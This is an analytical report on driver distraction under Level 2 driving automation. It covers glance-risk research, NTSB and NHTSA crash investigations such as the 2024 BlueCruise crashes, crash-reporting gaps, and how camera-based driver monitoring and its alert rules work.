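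Horrey and Wickens found that drivers responded more slowly after longer glances away from the road. This suggests that drivers do not regain awareness as soon as they look back, but the experiment does not show how long they take to regain it.

The Saab drivers' gaze had still not returned to its attentive level ten seconds after the buffer ran out, which means that one look up often does not end a distracted spell. This does not show that rebuilding awareness takes more than ten seconds, because many of these drivers may have gone back to what they were doing.

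What a driver sees before looking away also matters. *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand* (Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström, 2021) covers 57 studies that briefly blocked drivers' view. How well people predict events while they cannot see depends partly on how long they looked beforehand and what information they took in. *Drivers’ Attention Strategies before Eyes-off-Road in Different Traffic Scenarios* reports that drivers gather more information from the road before a two-second loss of view, and adapt what they look at to the traffic.

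How long a driver needs to look at the road probably depends on what they have to find out. A brief look, or even peripheral vision, is enough to judge the car's position in its lane. Telling whether a distant vehicle is stationary takes longer, because its image grows slowly. Lane centering keeps the car in its lane, which leaves the driver with the slower judgment. A refill time that is long enough for a driver who steers may therefore be too short for one who supervises.

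### Minimum required attention

A fixed limit on glance duration treats a two-second glance the same everywhere, though it may be harmless on an empty, straight road and dangerous beside a busy slip road. In *Minimum Required Attention*, Kircher and Ahlström argue that many definitions of inattention are unreasonably strict, while others depend on hindsight, so that a driver counts as inattentive because something went wrong. Under their theory, drivers are attentive as long as they gather enough information for the demands of the situation, and they may use the rest of their visual capacity as they like.

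*Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) explains how to apply this. For each situation, an analyst lists the target areas the driver needs information from, given the traffic rules and where the driver intends to go. Each target area has a zone, the stretch of the driver's path within which the driver must check it. The check is required even if the area turns out to be empty, because the driver needs to know whether traffic is there.

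Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second in the lane next to a slip road has a 120-metre zone in which to check for joining traffic. The driver crosses the zone in 4 seconds and in that time must look at the slip road, the road ahead and, if they may need to move over, the mirror and the next lane. A two-second look at a screen within the zone takes up half of the available time, while the same look half a kilometre earlier may take up none of it.

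Studies in which drivers' vision is blocked support the idea that the demand varies. According to Kujala and colleagues, drivers choose shorter periods without vision at higher speeds, in narrower lanes, in sharper bends and when dealing with other traffic, such as when moving to the fast lane. Motorways allow longer periods without vision than city streets, despite the higher speed. In one simulator study, drivers who permanently lost their view in a motorway bend with other traffic avoided a crash for about 7 seconds on average, but this does not mean they could safely look away for that long. Drivers are much more careful when they can choose when to look up. In one study, they did so after about 40 per cent of the estimated time to line crossing.

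Older drivers, on average, need to see the road for more of the time than younger drivers, and experienced drivers predict the car's position better than beginners. Even a limit that changed with the road would therefore fit some drivers poorly.

The theory's weak point is that it requires judging whether a driver has looked at a target enough. Ahlström and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to determine this, or whether peripheral vision would have been enough. The analyst also has to know what the driver intends, which a camera cannot record.

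*Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* (Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher, 2021) took a step towards automating the method with AttenD2.0, which has a separate buffer for each target. According to a 2021 survey of driver monitoring by Halin and colleagues, some buffers, such as those for the road ahead and the mirrors, are always present, while others appear when the car reaches an on-ramp or another feature that requires a check. A buffer fills while the driver looks at its target and drains otherwise. If any buffer runs out, the driver counts as inattentive. The original AttenD would count a driver who stares straight ahead past a busy on-ramp as attentive, but AttenD2.0 would not.

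The table applies the four approaches to hypothetical drivers who all travel at motorway speed and start with a full buffer. NHTSA's 12-second limit applies to devices, so that column shows only whether the same glances would meet the limit in a device test.

| What the driver does | Single glance over 2 s | Total over 12 s | AttenD | Minimum required attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at a screen once for 2.5 s on an empty straight | Yes | No | Distracted | May be attentive |
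| Looks at a phone four times for 0.8 s, with 0.4 s between looks | No | No | Distracted | Depends on the road |
| Looks at a screen for 1.5 s and misses a lorry joining from a slip road | No | No | Not distracted | Inattentive |
| Looks at a screen thirty times for 0.5 s in five minutes | No | Yes | Not distracted | Probably attentive |

Minimum required attention comes closest to describing what makes a glance dangerous, but it is also the hardest to measure. Level 2 automation makes it harder still, because the system can fail silently anywhere. An analyst can mark a zone for attention before a junction or slip road, which the driver can see coming, but not before a silent failure. On an empty straight, a driver might be able to look away for ten seconds if the steering is certain to keep working, but for only a second or two if it is not.

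Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, try to bring the car's contribution into the calculation. They score the driver's and the vehicle's available resources from 0 to 1 and, for a road of a given complexity, define:

cumulative deficit = (1 − vehicle score) + (1 − driver score) − 1

A positive result means that driver and car together cannot manage the whole driving task. If the car scores 0.6 and a distracted driver 0.3, the deficit is 0.4 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.1. The framework is a proposal, and nobody can yet calculate the scores reliably. The sum also assumes that driver and car cooperate perfectly, a strong assumption under Level 2. A car may score well because it steers well, but good steering does not compensate for a driver who has not seen a stopped lorry.

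### Do the manual figures apply to Level 2?

The 100-Car and SHRP 2 figures probably exaggerate the danger of an ordinary glance under Level 2 automation, because a working system removes much of the danger behind their odds ratios. Lane centering corrects the drift that builds up while a manual driver looks away. ACC normally responds when the vehicle ahead brakes, which was the usual trigger in the SHRP 2 events. Kujala and colleagues cite studies in which ACC and lane keeping assistance reduced how much drivers needed to see.

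Looking away can be dangerous when the system fails, because the driver has to understand what has gone wrong before taking over. In Louw's simulator, a visual task delayed the takeover. Drivers also look away for longer under Level 2. The 100-Car study's average risk for glances "over two seconds" comes from people who had to steer, and few of those glances can have lasted five seconds. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many glances last that long.

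Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of the same product:

crashes per hour = N × L × F

N is the number of situations per hour that the car does not handle by itself, L is the share of these that arise while the driver is looking away, and F is the share of those that end in a crash. Multiplying the three gives the number of crashes per hour that involve looking away. Suppose automation cuts N by 90 per cent, while L doubles and F becomes four times as high. The crash rate is then 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 times what it was, or 20 per cent lower. If automation cuts N by only 80 per cent, the rate is 1.6 times what it was, or 60 per cent higher. A small error in the estimated reduction in N is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion, and N is the hardest of the three to measure.

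Evidence specific to Level 2 exists for L and F. The Tesla recordings show that owners look away for more of the time with Autopilot on. As for F, 3 of the 24 drivers who were reading email in the Iowa simulator hit the deer. The Volvo test-track experiment even allows a rough odds ratio. Of the 16 drivers in its last and largest part who crashed, 6 had glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash:

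odds ratio = (6 × 41) / (10 × 3) = 8.2

With so few drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.2 figure runs from about 1.7 to 39. The 8.2 is not comparable with the 2.19 from the 100-Car study, because every Volvo driver faced an obstacle that the car did not respond to. It describes the effect of a glance once the automation has failed, whereas the 100-Car figure also reflects how rarely anything goes wrong.

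Figures from manual driving are therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk under Level 2. The general pattern, that longer glances are more dangerous, is more likely to hold because it follows from how the cars move. A longer glance is more likely to coincide with a failure and leaves less time to respond. A two-second limit for Level 2 is best treated as a cautious convention with some support from manual driving, not as a measured threshold.

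### What a true risk curve would need

A risk curve for Level 2 would show, for each glance length, how many glances of that length end in a crash:

risk of a glance of length d = crashes during or just after such glances / all such glances

Estimating the risk of long glances requires knowing how often drivers make them, which crash reports do not record. Finding that half of the drivers who crashed had looked away for more than three seconds would be alarming if such glances were rare, but unremarkable if half of all drivers made them. To measure this exposure, researchers would have to record drivers' eyes continuously during uneventful Level 2 driving, along with speed, traffic, road type and which functions were on. They would also need to record the same people driving manually on the same roads. Otherwise, careless drivers or easy roads could distort the risk curve, as they can in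 the 100-Car data.

Estimating N would require recordings that include situations the system failed to handle but that passed without harm, even if the driver never noticed. A study that starts from takeovers misses these situations.

Crashes cut glances short, which can distort estimates of how risk changes with glance length. If a driver hits a stopped car two seconds into what would have been a five-second look at a phone, researchers record a two-second glance. Simply counting crashes by recorded glance length would make short glances look more dangerous than they are, and long ones safer. Researchers could avoid this bias by calculating the crash risk at each moment of a glance, given that the driver is still looking away.

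The main obstacle is the small number of crashes. Suppose a study collects 70 crashes, about as many as the 100-Car study, of which 10 follow a glance of over five seconds and 60 involve no glance away. Even with unlimited uneventful driving for comparison, an odds ratio of 2 would have a confidence interval of about 1.0 to 3.9, which is barely enough to show that very long glances are dangerous. Estimating the risk for several glance lengths, at different speeds and on different road types, would take many times more crashes. Near-crashes are more common, but they usually require someone to brake or swerve, so a study that relies on them will undercount the drivers who never looked up.

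## What crash investigations and crash records show

Investigators can sometimes establish where a driver looked in the last seconds before a crash. One of the most detailed public examples involving Level 2 automation is a 2024 crash in San Antonio, Texas, in which the driver looked back and forth between the road and the car's centre screen. Databases covering thousands of crashes contain far less detail about each one and rarely show where the driver was looking.

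### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda CR-V in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in BlueCruise's hands-free mode, and neither its driver nor the car braked or steered away. The Honda's driver died. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

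The road was straight and lit, with little traffic. The NTSB found that an approaching driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, saw the Honda and narrowly avoided it by changing lanes.

The Ford's driver monitoring system stored five seconds of gaze data. The table gives the glances in order, with distances calculated from the speed at impact.

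| Time before impact | Driver looked at | For | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds, according to the durations in the NTSB's analysis. Those durations add up to the full five seconds, but an earlier passage of the report gives the total time spent looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds. The system took five samples a second, so each duration could be off by about 0.2 seconds.

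The look at the road 3.6 seconds before impact, when the Honda was 120 metres away, was probably the driver's last real chance to avoid the crash. Stopping from this speed takes 131 metres with a 1.5-second response and hard braking, so braking then would not have stopped the car in time but would have cut the impact speed to about 44 km/h. The driver also still had time to steer around the Honda. But during a 0.4-second look from that distance, the image of a car widens by only about a tenth of a degree, which makes it hard to tell that the car is stationary. By the next look, the driver had 1.6 seconds left, barely enough to begin responding.

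A low expectation of hazards probably made these short looks even less useful. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched very brief clips of road scenes. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, people needed clips of no more than about 0.45 seconds to detect most of the hazards. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained one, people missed obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is much closer to the rare-hazard condition.

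The car had alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant he had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. The NTSB adds these two periods to the four seconds in the table and estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

That estimate of 14 to 20 seconds covers roughly the last 35 seconds before the crash rather than the last 30. The glance that triggered the alert at 29 seconds must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash, so only about one second of it falls within the last 30. The documented time looking away in those 30 seconds is therefore about 10 to 13 seconds. Both true totals could be higher, because the NTSB does not account for every second between the alerts and the final glances.

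Throughout the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. None of his looks at the screen exceeded the common two-second limit, and only a look of 5 seconds would have triggered another alert. AttenD, an algorithm that drains a time buffer when the driver looks away and refills it when he looks back, would have classified him as distracted 2.3 seconds before impact, assuming the buffer was full at the start of the table. That would have been 0.4 seconds too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond and 1.2 seconds to steer clear.

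Distraction explains this crash better than intoxication or fatigue does. Police saw no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated, though Texas did not require a blood test, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. He said he was following directions to a charging station and might have glanced at the screen. A still image from 2 seconds before impact shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open. This fits a downward look at the screen, where the gaze data indicate he was looking at that moment, but one image cannot rule out drowsiness.

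The evidence that he relied too much on the automation is less direct. The NTSB infers overreliance from his glances, the earlier alerts, and signs that he understood the system's limits. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles (19,000 km), but he declined an interview with investigators. Without recordings of his manual driving, it is impossible to know how much less he would have looked at the screen if he had been steering.

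### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The impact pushed the Elantra into a Toyota Prius that had broken down in front of it. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the Ford alerted its driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her as looking at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, phone-shaped object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel.

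Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and asked a driver to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The gaze data from the crash are therefore compatible with either watching the road or reading a phone.

The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using the phone. Phone records show no call or text message at the moment of the crash, but they do not cover activity in other apps, and police could not download the phone's data.

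Even if the driver was reading the phone, the crash cannot show how much difference that made. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a blood test also found cannabis. An intoxicated driver may respond late or not at all to a stopped car, even while looking straight at it.

The Ford's speed and an obstructed view may also have contributed to the crash. At that speed, the bend gave a driver about 5 seconds to see the Elantra and stop, and stopping took 3.8 seconds. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars shortly before. If the Genesis hid the Elantra for more than 1.2 of those 5 seconds, even a sober driver watching the road could not have stopped in time. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes because the Ford's data on vehicles ahead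 cover only the last 2 seconds.

San Antonio is therefore much better evidence about visual distraction.

### Earlier crashes

Before the Ford crashes, the NTSB had investigated several involving Teslas on Autopilot. Teslas hit lorries crossing their path in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. Another hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, in 2018. In each case, the NTSB found that the probable cause included driver inattention due to overreliance on automation.

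Investigators inferred this inattention largely from the drivers' failure to respond to obvious hazards when they had enough time. This is weaker evidence than a recording of where the drivers were looking. On Volvo's test track, drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still failed to steer, because they expected the car to act. Investigators may therefore be right that a driver was not supervising properly even if the driver was not looking away.

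The 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, differs because the Tesla first steered out of its lane as the motorway split, then hit a barrier. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. Investigators had no second-by-second record of his glances like the one from San Antonio, so the case cannot show how long a look away was too long.

### Defect investigations

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. NHTSA also looks for patterns across many crashes. Its investigations usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, which it upgrades to an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants more work.

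NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot concerned Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles or lorries with warning signs. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which by then covered 830,000 cars, to an engineering analysis (Fortune, 2022). NHTSA found that people were using Autopilot where its capabilities were limited, and that many drivers took no action to avoid a crash despite warnings from the car.

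In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars through a software update. According to *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's driver-assistance features did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Weatherbed, in *Tesla’s Autopilot is under investigation again following ‘recall’ software update*, reports that cars with the update also crashed, and that NHTSA opened a new investigation in April 2024 into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

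In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving fails to detect when fog or other conditions impair its cameras' view and to warn the driver. Nine crashes, one of them fatal, prompted NHTSA to upgrade the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, Newsday reports.

NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* describes that case as still open shortly before the NTSB's March 2026 meeting on the two Ford crashes.

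The newest of these investigations concerns Comma, which sells windscreen-mounted devices that run openpilot, the add-on system used in the ADAS-TO recordings. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 21 September 2026, covering about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the five injured 11 others.

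One fatal crash happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), it appears to match a crash in which a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The Comma device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for any defect.

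汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) cautions that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. NHTSA has confirmed only that the Comma system was on or engaged in several of the crashes. The agency's initial concern is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. That would explain why the cars did not brake automatically, but the drivers' failure to brake would still need a separate explanation.

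The Comma investigation still appears to be at the preliminary stage. An upgrade would normally appear as a new case, and none of the ten cases NHTSA opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 concerns Comma.

### What carmakers report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use in the 30 seconds beforehand. The order applies if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

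Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent the company some driving data, but the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed.

Tesla receives much more crash information directly from its cars. The NTSB found that Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes by December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total for all carmakers, while Ford had reported 35. These figures are a poor guide to which system is more dangerous, as a rough calculation from the NTSB's percentages shows:

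| Reports, July 2021 to December 2025 | Tesla | All other carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 2,439 | about 430 |
| Data sent by the car | about 2,020 | about 110 |
| Other sources, such as drivers' complaints | about 415 | about 320 |

Tesla reported nearly six times as many crashes as all other carmakers combined, but only about 1.3 times as many from sources other than the cars' own data. The second ratio probably understates Tesla's share, because Tesla would have learned of some of the crashes in its cars' data through complaints anyway. The smaller ratio still suggests that much of the gap reflects how carmakers find out about crashes. Neither ratio accounts for how far people drove with each system.

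According to CBT News, Tesla told regulators in the Full Self-Driving investigation that it may have underreported crashes because of limits in its data and labelling.

Missing details in crash records are as serious a problem for studying distraction as missing crashes. US rules do not require cars to record whether Level 2 automation was on or where the driver was looking. A 2024 amendment lengthened the standard crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds but added no automation data, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to add them. The record of the driver's glances in the San Antonio crash exists because Ford chose to store it, and investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve it. Another module in the car should have saved images of the road ahead but recorded nothing of the crash.

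NHTSA staff treat the data cautiously. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyses crashes at higher levels of automation that were reported under the order. It presents the results as descriptive statistics and states that "no safety claims are being made".

NHTSA wants to extend the data collection for three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports this, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, objects to the growing cost. NHTSA expects 3,704 driver-assistance crash reports a year.

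### What police reports miss

Police reports cover many crashes that carmakers never hear about, but they are a poor source on phone use. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving phone apps that people had chosen to install, using nearly 17,000 matched crashes in four states between 2021 and 2024.

The apps recorded calls, phone handling, and times when the screen was unlocked but the driver was not touching it. The table adds these categories together.

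| Phone use | Two-vehicle crashes (15,301) | Single-vehicle crashes (1,543) |
|---|---|---|
| App data, last 30 s before impact | 1,230 (8.0%) | 107 (6.9%) |
| App data, last 10 s before impact | 691 (4.5%) | 65 (4.2%) |
| Police reports | 39 (0.3%) | 9 (0.6%) |

IIHS describes the undercount as at least sevenfold, but the totals for the last 30 seconds imply a larger gap, about 12-fold for single-vehicle crashes and 32-fold for two-vehicle crashes. Even when both sources recorded phone use, they usually disagreed about what the driver was doing, and they agreed in only three of the matched crashes.

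Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers matched records. They treated an app record and a police report as the same crash if they fell within 15 minutes and one mile of each other, so they may have paired some records of different crashes. But mismatches are unlikely to explain why police recorded phone use so rarely across the whole sample. Police often have to rely on witnesses, who may not see a phone, and drivers, who have reason not to mention it.

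The app data also do not record where drivers were looking, and an unlocked phone may only have been showing a map. IIHS could not tell whether the phone user was at fault or whether distraction caused the crash. People who agree to let an app monitor their driving may use their phones less than other drivers do.

The study did not analyze cars with Level 2 automation separately, so it cannot show whether phone use before crashes is more common with the system on. It does show that a police report with no mention of a phone is weak evidence that the driver wasn't using one. Phone data also would not record a distraction like the one in San Antonio, where the driver was looking at a screen built into the car.

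Undercounting could also distort comparisons between automated and manual driving. If police ask more questions after a crash in which the driver mentions Autopilot, they may find phone use in a larger share of those crashes than in manual-driving crashes, even if the true shares are the same.

### Whether Level 2 lowers crash rates

Researchers can also compare the crash rates of cars with and without Level 2 automation, which does not require knowing where each driver was looking. If the automated steering and speed control prevent more crashes than distraction causes, cars with the system should crash less often.

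Jessica Cicchino of IIHS studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She compared cars that had Level 2 automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as AEB and lane departure warning. The NTSB, which cites a 2024 version of the study, reports that Level 2 automation did not lower crash rates once she accounted for other factors, such as headlight quality. She concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

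This is evidence against assuming that Level 2 automation makes a car safer overall. The comparison with cars that already have automatic emergency braking (AEB) matters because AEB reduces rear-end crashes on its own. If researchers compared cars with Level 2 automation to older cars without AEB, they could credit steering support with preventing crashes that AEB had prevented.

Overall crash rates can be similar with and without Level 2 automation even if the system changes the risk while it is on, because owners use it for only part of their driving, much of it on motorways, where crashes are relatively rare. If that part of their driving would account for 10 per cent of their crashes without the system, a 30 per cent rise or fall in risk while the system is on would change the total by only 3 per cent.

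A study comparing two equally large groups of cars would need almost 9,000 crashes in each group for a 3 per cent difference to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. A null result therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm while the system is on. Insurance claims can supply large numbers of crashes, but if they show only which cars had the system and not when it was on, driving with it off still dilutes any effect.

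Differences between owners can also affect the comparison, because people who pay for extra equipment may drive more, or more carefully, than people who buy the basic version. The cars in Cicchino's study predate the 2022 Mach-E's hands-free system and gaze monitoring, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

### Why investigated crashes cannot give a rate

The NTSB found driver inattention or disengagement in every Level 2 crash discussed here. These findings don't show how often inattentive drivers crash, because investigators select cases in which both the car and the driver failed. They usually have nothing to investigate when a driver looks up and steers around a stopped car.

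Suppose that Level 2 cars fail to respond to a stopped vehicle 1,000 times. In 100 of these cases the driver is looking away, and 20 of those drivers crash. In the other 900 the driver is watching the road, and 2 crash. Investigators who examined all 22 crashes would find that the driver was looking away in 91 per cent of them. They could not tell from the crashes alone that 80 per cent of the drivers who looked away did not crash, because they would not see those 80 drivers or the 898 attentive drivers who also avoided a collision.

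The NTSB's choice of which crashes to investigate adds another bias, because it examines few road crashes and is more likely to pick severe ones involving new technology. Its cases include several collisions with stationary vehicles and only one lane departure, but lane departures may not be less common, since many may end in minor scrapes against barriers, which the NTSB is unlikely to investigate.

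Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how far people drive with the system on. A fair comparison with manual driving has to use similar roads, because motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets.

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report the miles people drive with automation on. NHTSA's reporting order did not add that requirement. In 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendation and replaced it with others on crash notification and data recording, which do not cover distance driven. At least some carmakers already have the figures. BMW, for example, can say how far its customers have driven hands-free.

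## How cars detect a distracted driver, and whether alerts work

The Ford in the San Antonio crash had a camera pointed at its driver's face, but its monitoring system rated him attentive for the last five seconds before the crash. A driver monitoring system measures attention indirectly, usually through force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze, and applies a rule to decide when to issue an alert. Either the measurement or the rule can fail, and a driver may also respond to an alert without going back to watching the road.

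### Sensing a hand on the wheel

The cheapest method uses the torque sensor that cars already have for power steering. While lane centering steers, a twist of the wheel that the motor did not cause suggests the driver is holding it. If the sensor detects no such twist for a set time, the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. In the 2022 Mach-E's hands-required mode, the first reminder is a message on the instrument panel after 15 seconds, in which time a car going 30 metres per second travels 450 metres.

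Steering-wheel torque is weak evidence of attention. A driver who is watching the road with both hands resting lightly on the wheel can still get a reminder, while one who is reading a phone can avoid it by applying torque with the other hand. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and, according to the NTSB, detected torque for 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of that time. The NTSB later asked six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

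In 2022 tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA), cars that watched the driver with a camera issued alerts much sooner than cars that relied on the steering wheel. European ratings now reflect this difference. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which grades Level 2 systems, gives a car that senses only steering torque none of the five points for detecting hands on the wheel. Touch sensors in the rim avoid some false reminders, but they reveal no more about where the driver is looking than torque sensors do.

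### From a face to an alert

A camera-based system works in six steps:

1. A camera on the steering column or near the mirror films the driver's face, usually in infrared light so that it also works at night.
2. Software locates the face and estimates which way the head is turned and where the pupils are.
3. From these, it calculates a line of sight.
4. It checks which zone of the cabin the line passes through. Ford's zones include the windscreen, the centre screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
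5. A timer runs while the gaze stays in any other zone.
6. When the timer reaches its limit, the car alerts the driver.

The 2022 Mach-E alerts a driver who looks away from the road for 5 seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there first and a chime follows 3 seconds later. Otherwise, the message and chime come at the same time. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, then brakes to 10 km/h or a complete stop. Looking at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds normally resets the timer.

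### Missed and false alarms

Some people turn their whole head towards a screen, while others move only their eyes. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which covers monitoring in all cars, calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements. Software that can no longer detect the pupils can still track the head, but it will miss a driver who glances down at a phone while facing forward.

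Gaze angle alone does not show whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, as the phone probably was in the Philadelphia crash. In the NTSB's test, the Mach-E correctly recognised looks just below the windscreen but not looks at the phone. Measuring the angle more precisely would not have helped, because the phone and the road lay in the same direction. The system would have to detect the phone itself, and a camera on the steering column may not have a clear view of it.

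Euro NCAP gives points for detecting phones in several high positions, including in front of the windscreen, but its test does not cover phones held in the central part of the driver's view, directly in line with the road ahead.

Monitoring can fail when something hides the driver's eyes. To score points, a car's monitoring must work in daylight and at night for drivers aged 16 to 80 of any skin tone, including those with beards or face masks. It is allowed to fail if the driver wears dark sunglasses, a cap or thick eyelash make-up, or has a hand at the top of the wheel, as long as the car notifies the driver within 10 seconds. The rules for Level 2 are stricter, awarding points only if the automation switches off within 10 seconds of the monitoring becoming unavailable.

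False alarms occur when the software misjudges where the driver is looking, or when it mistakes a driving-related glance for distraction, such as a check of the side window before a lane change. They can outnumber correct alerts even if they are infrequent. Suppose a driver looks away for more than 3 seconds twice an hour and the system detects both looks. If it also wrongly alerts an attentive driver once every ten minutes, six of its eight alerts per hour are false, and the driver has good reason to find the alerts annoying.

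A longer time limit reduces false alarms but lets drivers look away for longer. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) is meant to discourage both problems. Laboratories check selected glances on a test track, with the driver wearing a randomly chosen accessory that partly hides the face. On public roads, the test driver notes irrelevant alerts, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if they would seriously annoy drivers. However, these are spot checks of performance that the carmaker has described in advance, so they give little evidence of how often the system fails in ordinary use.

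### When the rules require an alert

The table compares Ford's design with three sets of rules. Each time is the longest a driver may look away before the first alert.

| | Status | One long look | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Ford's own choice | 5 s | Not counted; 0.2 s on the road resets the timer |
| Euro NCAP, July 2026 | Points towards a safety rating | 3 to 4 s, or longer under Level 2 in easy conditions | 10 s in total within 30 s, or another method |
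| EU distraction-warning rule | Compulsory for new cars | 3.5 s above 50 km/h; 6 s at 20 to 50 km/h | Not covered |
| UN Regulation 171 | Approval of Level 2 systems | 5 s | Carmaker must have a method, but no limit is set |

In the United States, IIHS also rates how well Level 2 systems monitor drivers. It tests how accurately they track the eyes and head and whether they detect a driver holding a phone-shaped object. It also checks how easy the systems are to fool, because some drivers try to evade monitoring. The NTSB says that IIHS and Consumer Reports have reached different conclusions about some of the same cars, which suggests that experts do not yet agree on what good monitoring is.

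The most important difference in the table concerns repeated short looks. Euro NCAP counts them together until the driver has looked at the road for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". The NTSB describes this as a 2-second look, but the current protocol sets no figure and carmakers declare their own. A carmaker could choose a look shorter than 2 seconds, which would make the count restart more easily. The 2-second figure in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), the version the NTSB cites, is how long the car must keep its emergency systems on a more sensitive setting after a distraction ends.

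Euro NCAP's limits can also be looser under Level 2 automation than in manual driving. A carmaker may extend a 3-second limit to 4.5 seconds in undemanding conditions, if the normal limit returns when, for example, pedestrians are present or the time to collision with a vehicle ahead falls to about 3 seconds. The longer limit makes sense on an empty road, but the car has to detect a danger before it can restore the normal one. If the sensors miss a stationary vehicle, the longer limit stays in force. Even if they detect it, 3 seconds is too little time to stop from 120 km/h, which takes about 3.9 seconds.

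The protocol also lets a carmaker suppress later distraction warnings once the driver has acknowledged the first one, provided the car makes its emergency systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted. The warnings return on the next journey.

The EU rule, Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, applies both in manual driving and under Level 2 automation. It has covered new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that 35 countries voted unanimously for R183, a new UN regulation based on the EU rule, which will extend a similar requirement beyond Europe. Both rules address prolonged looks away.

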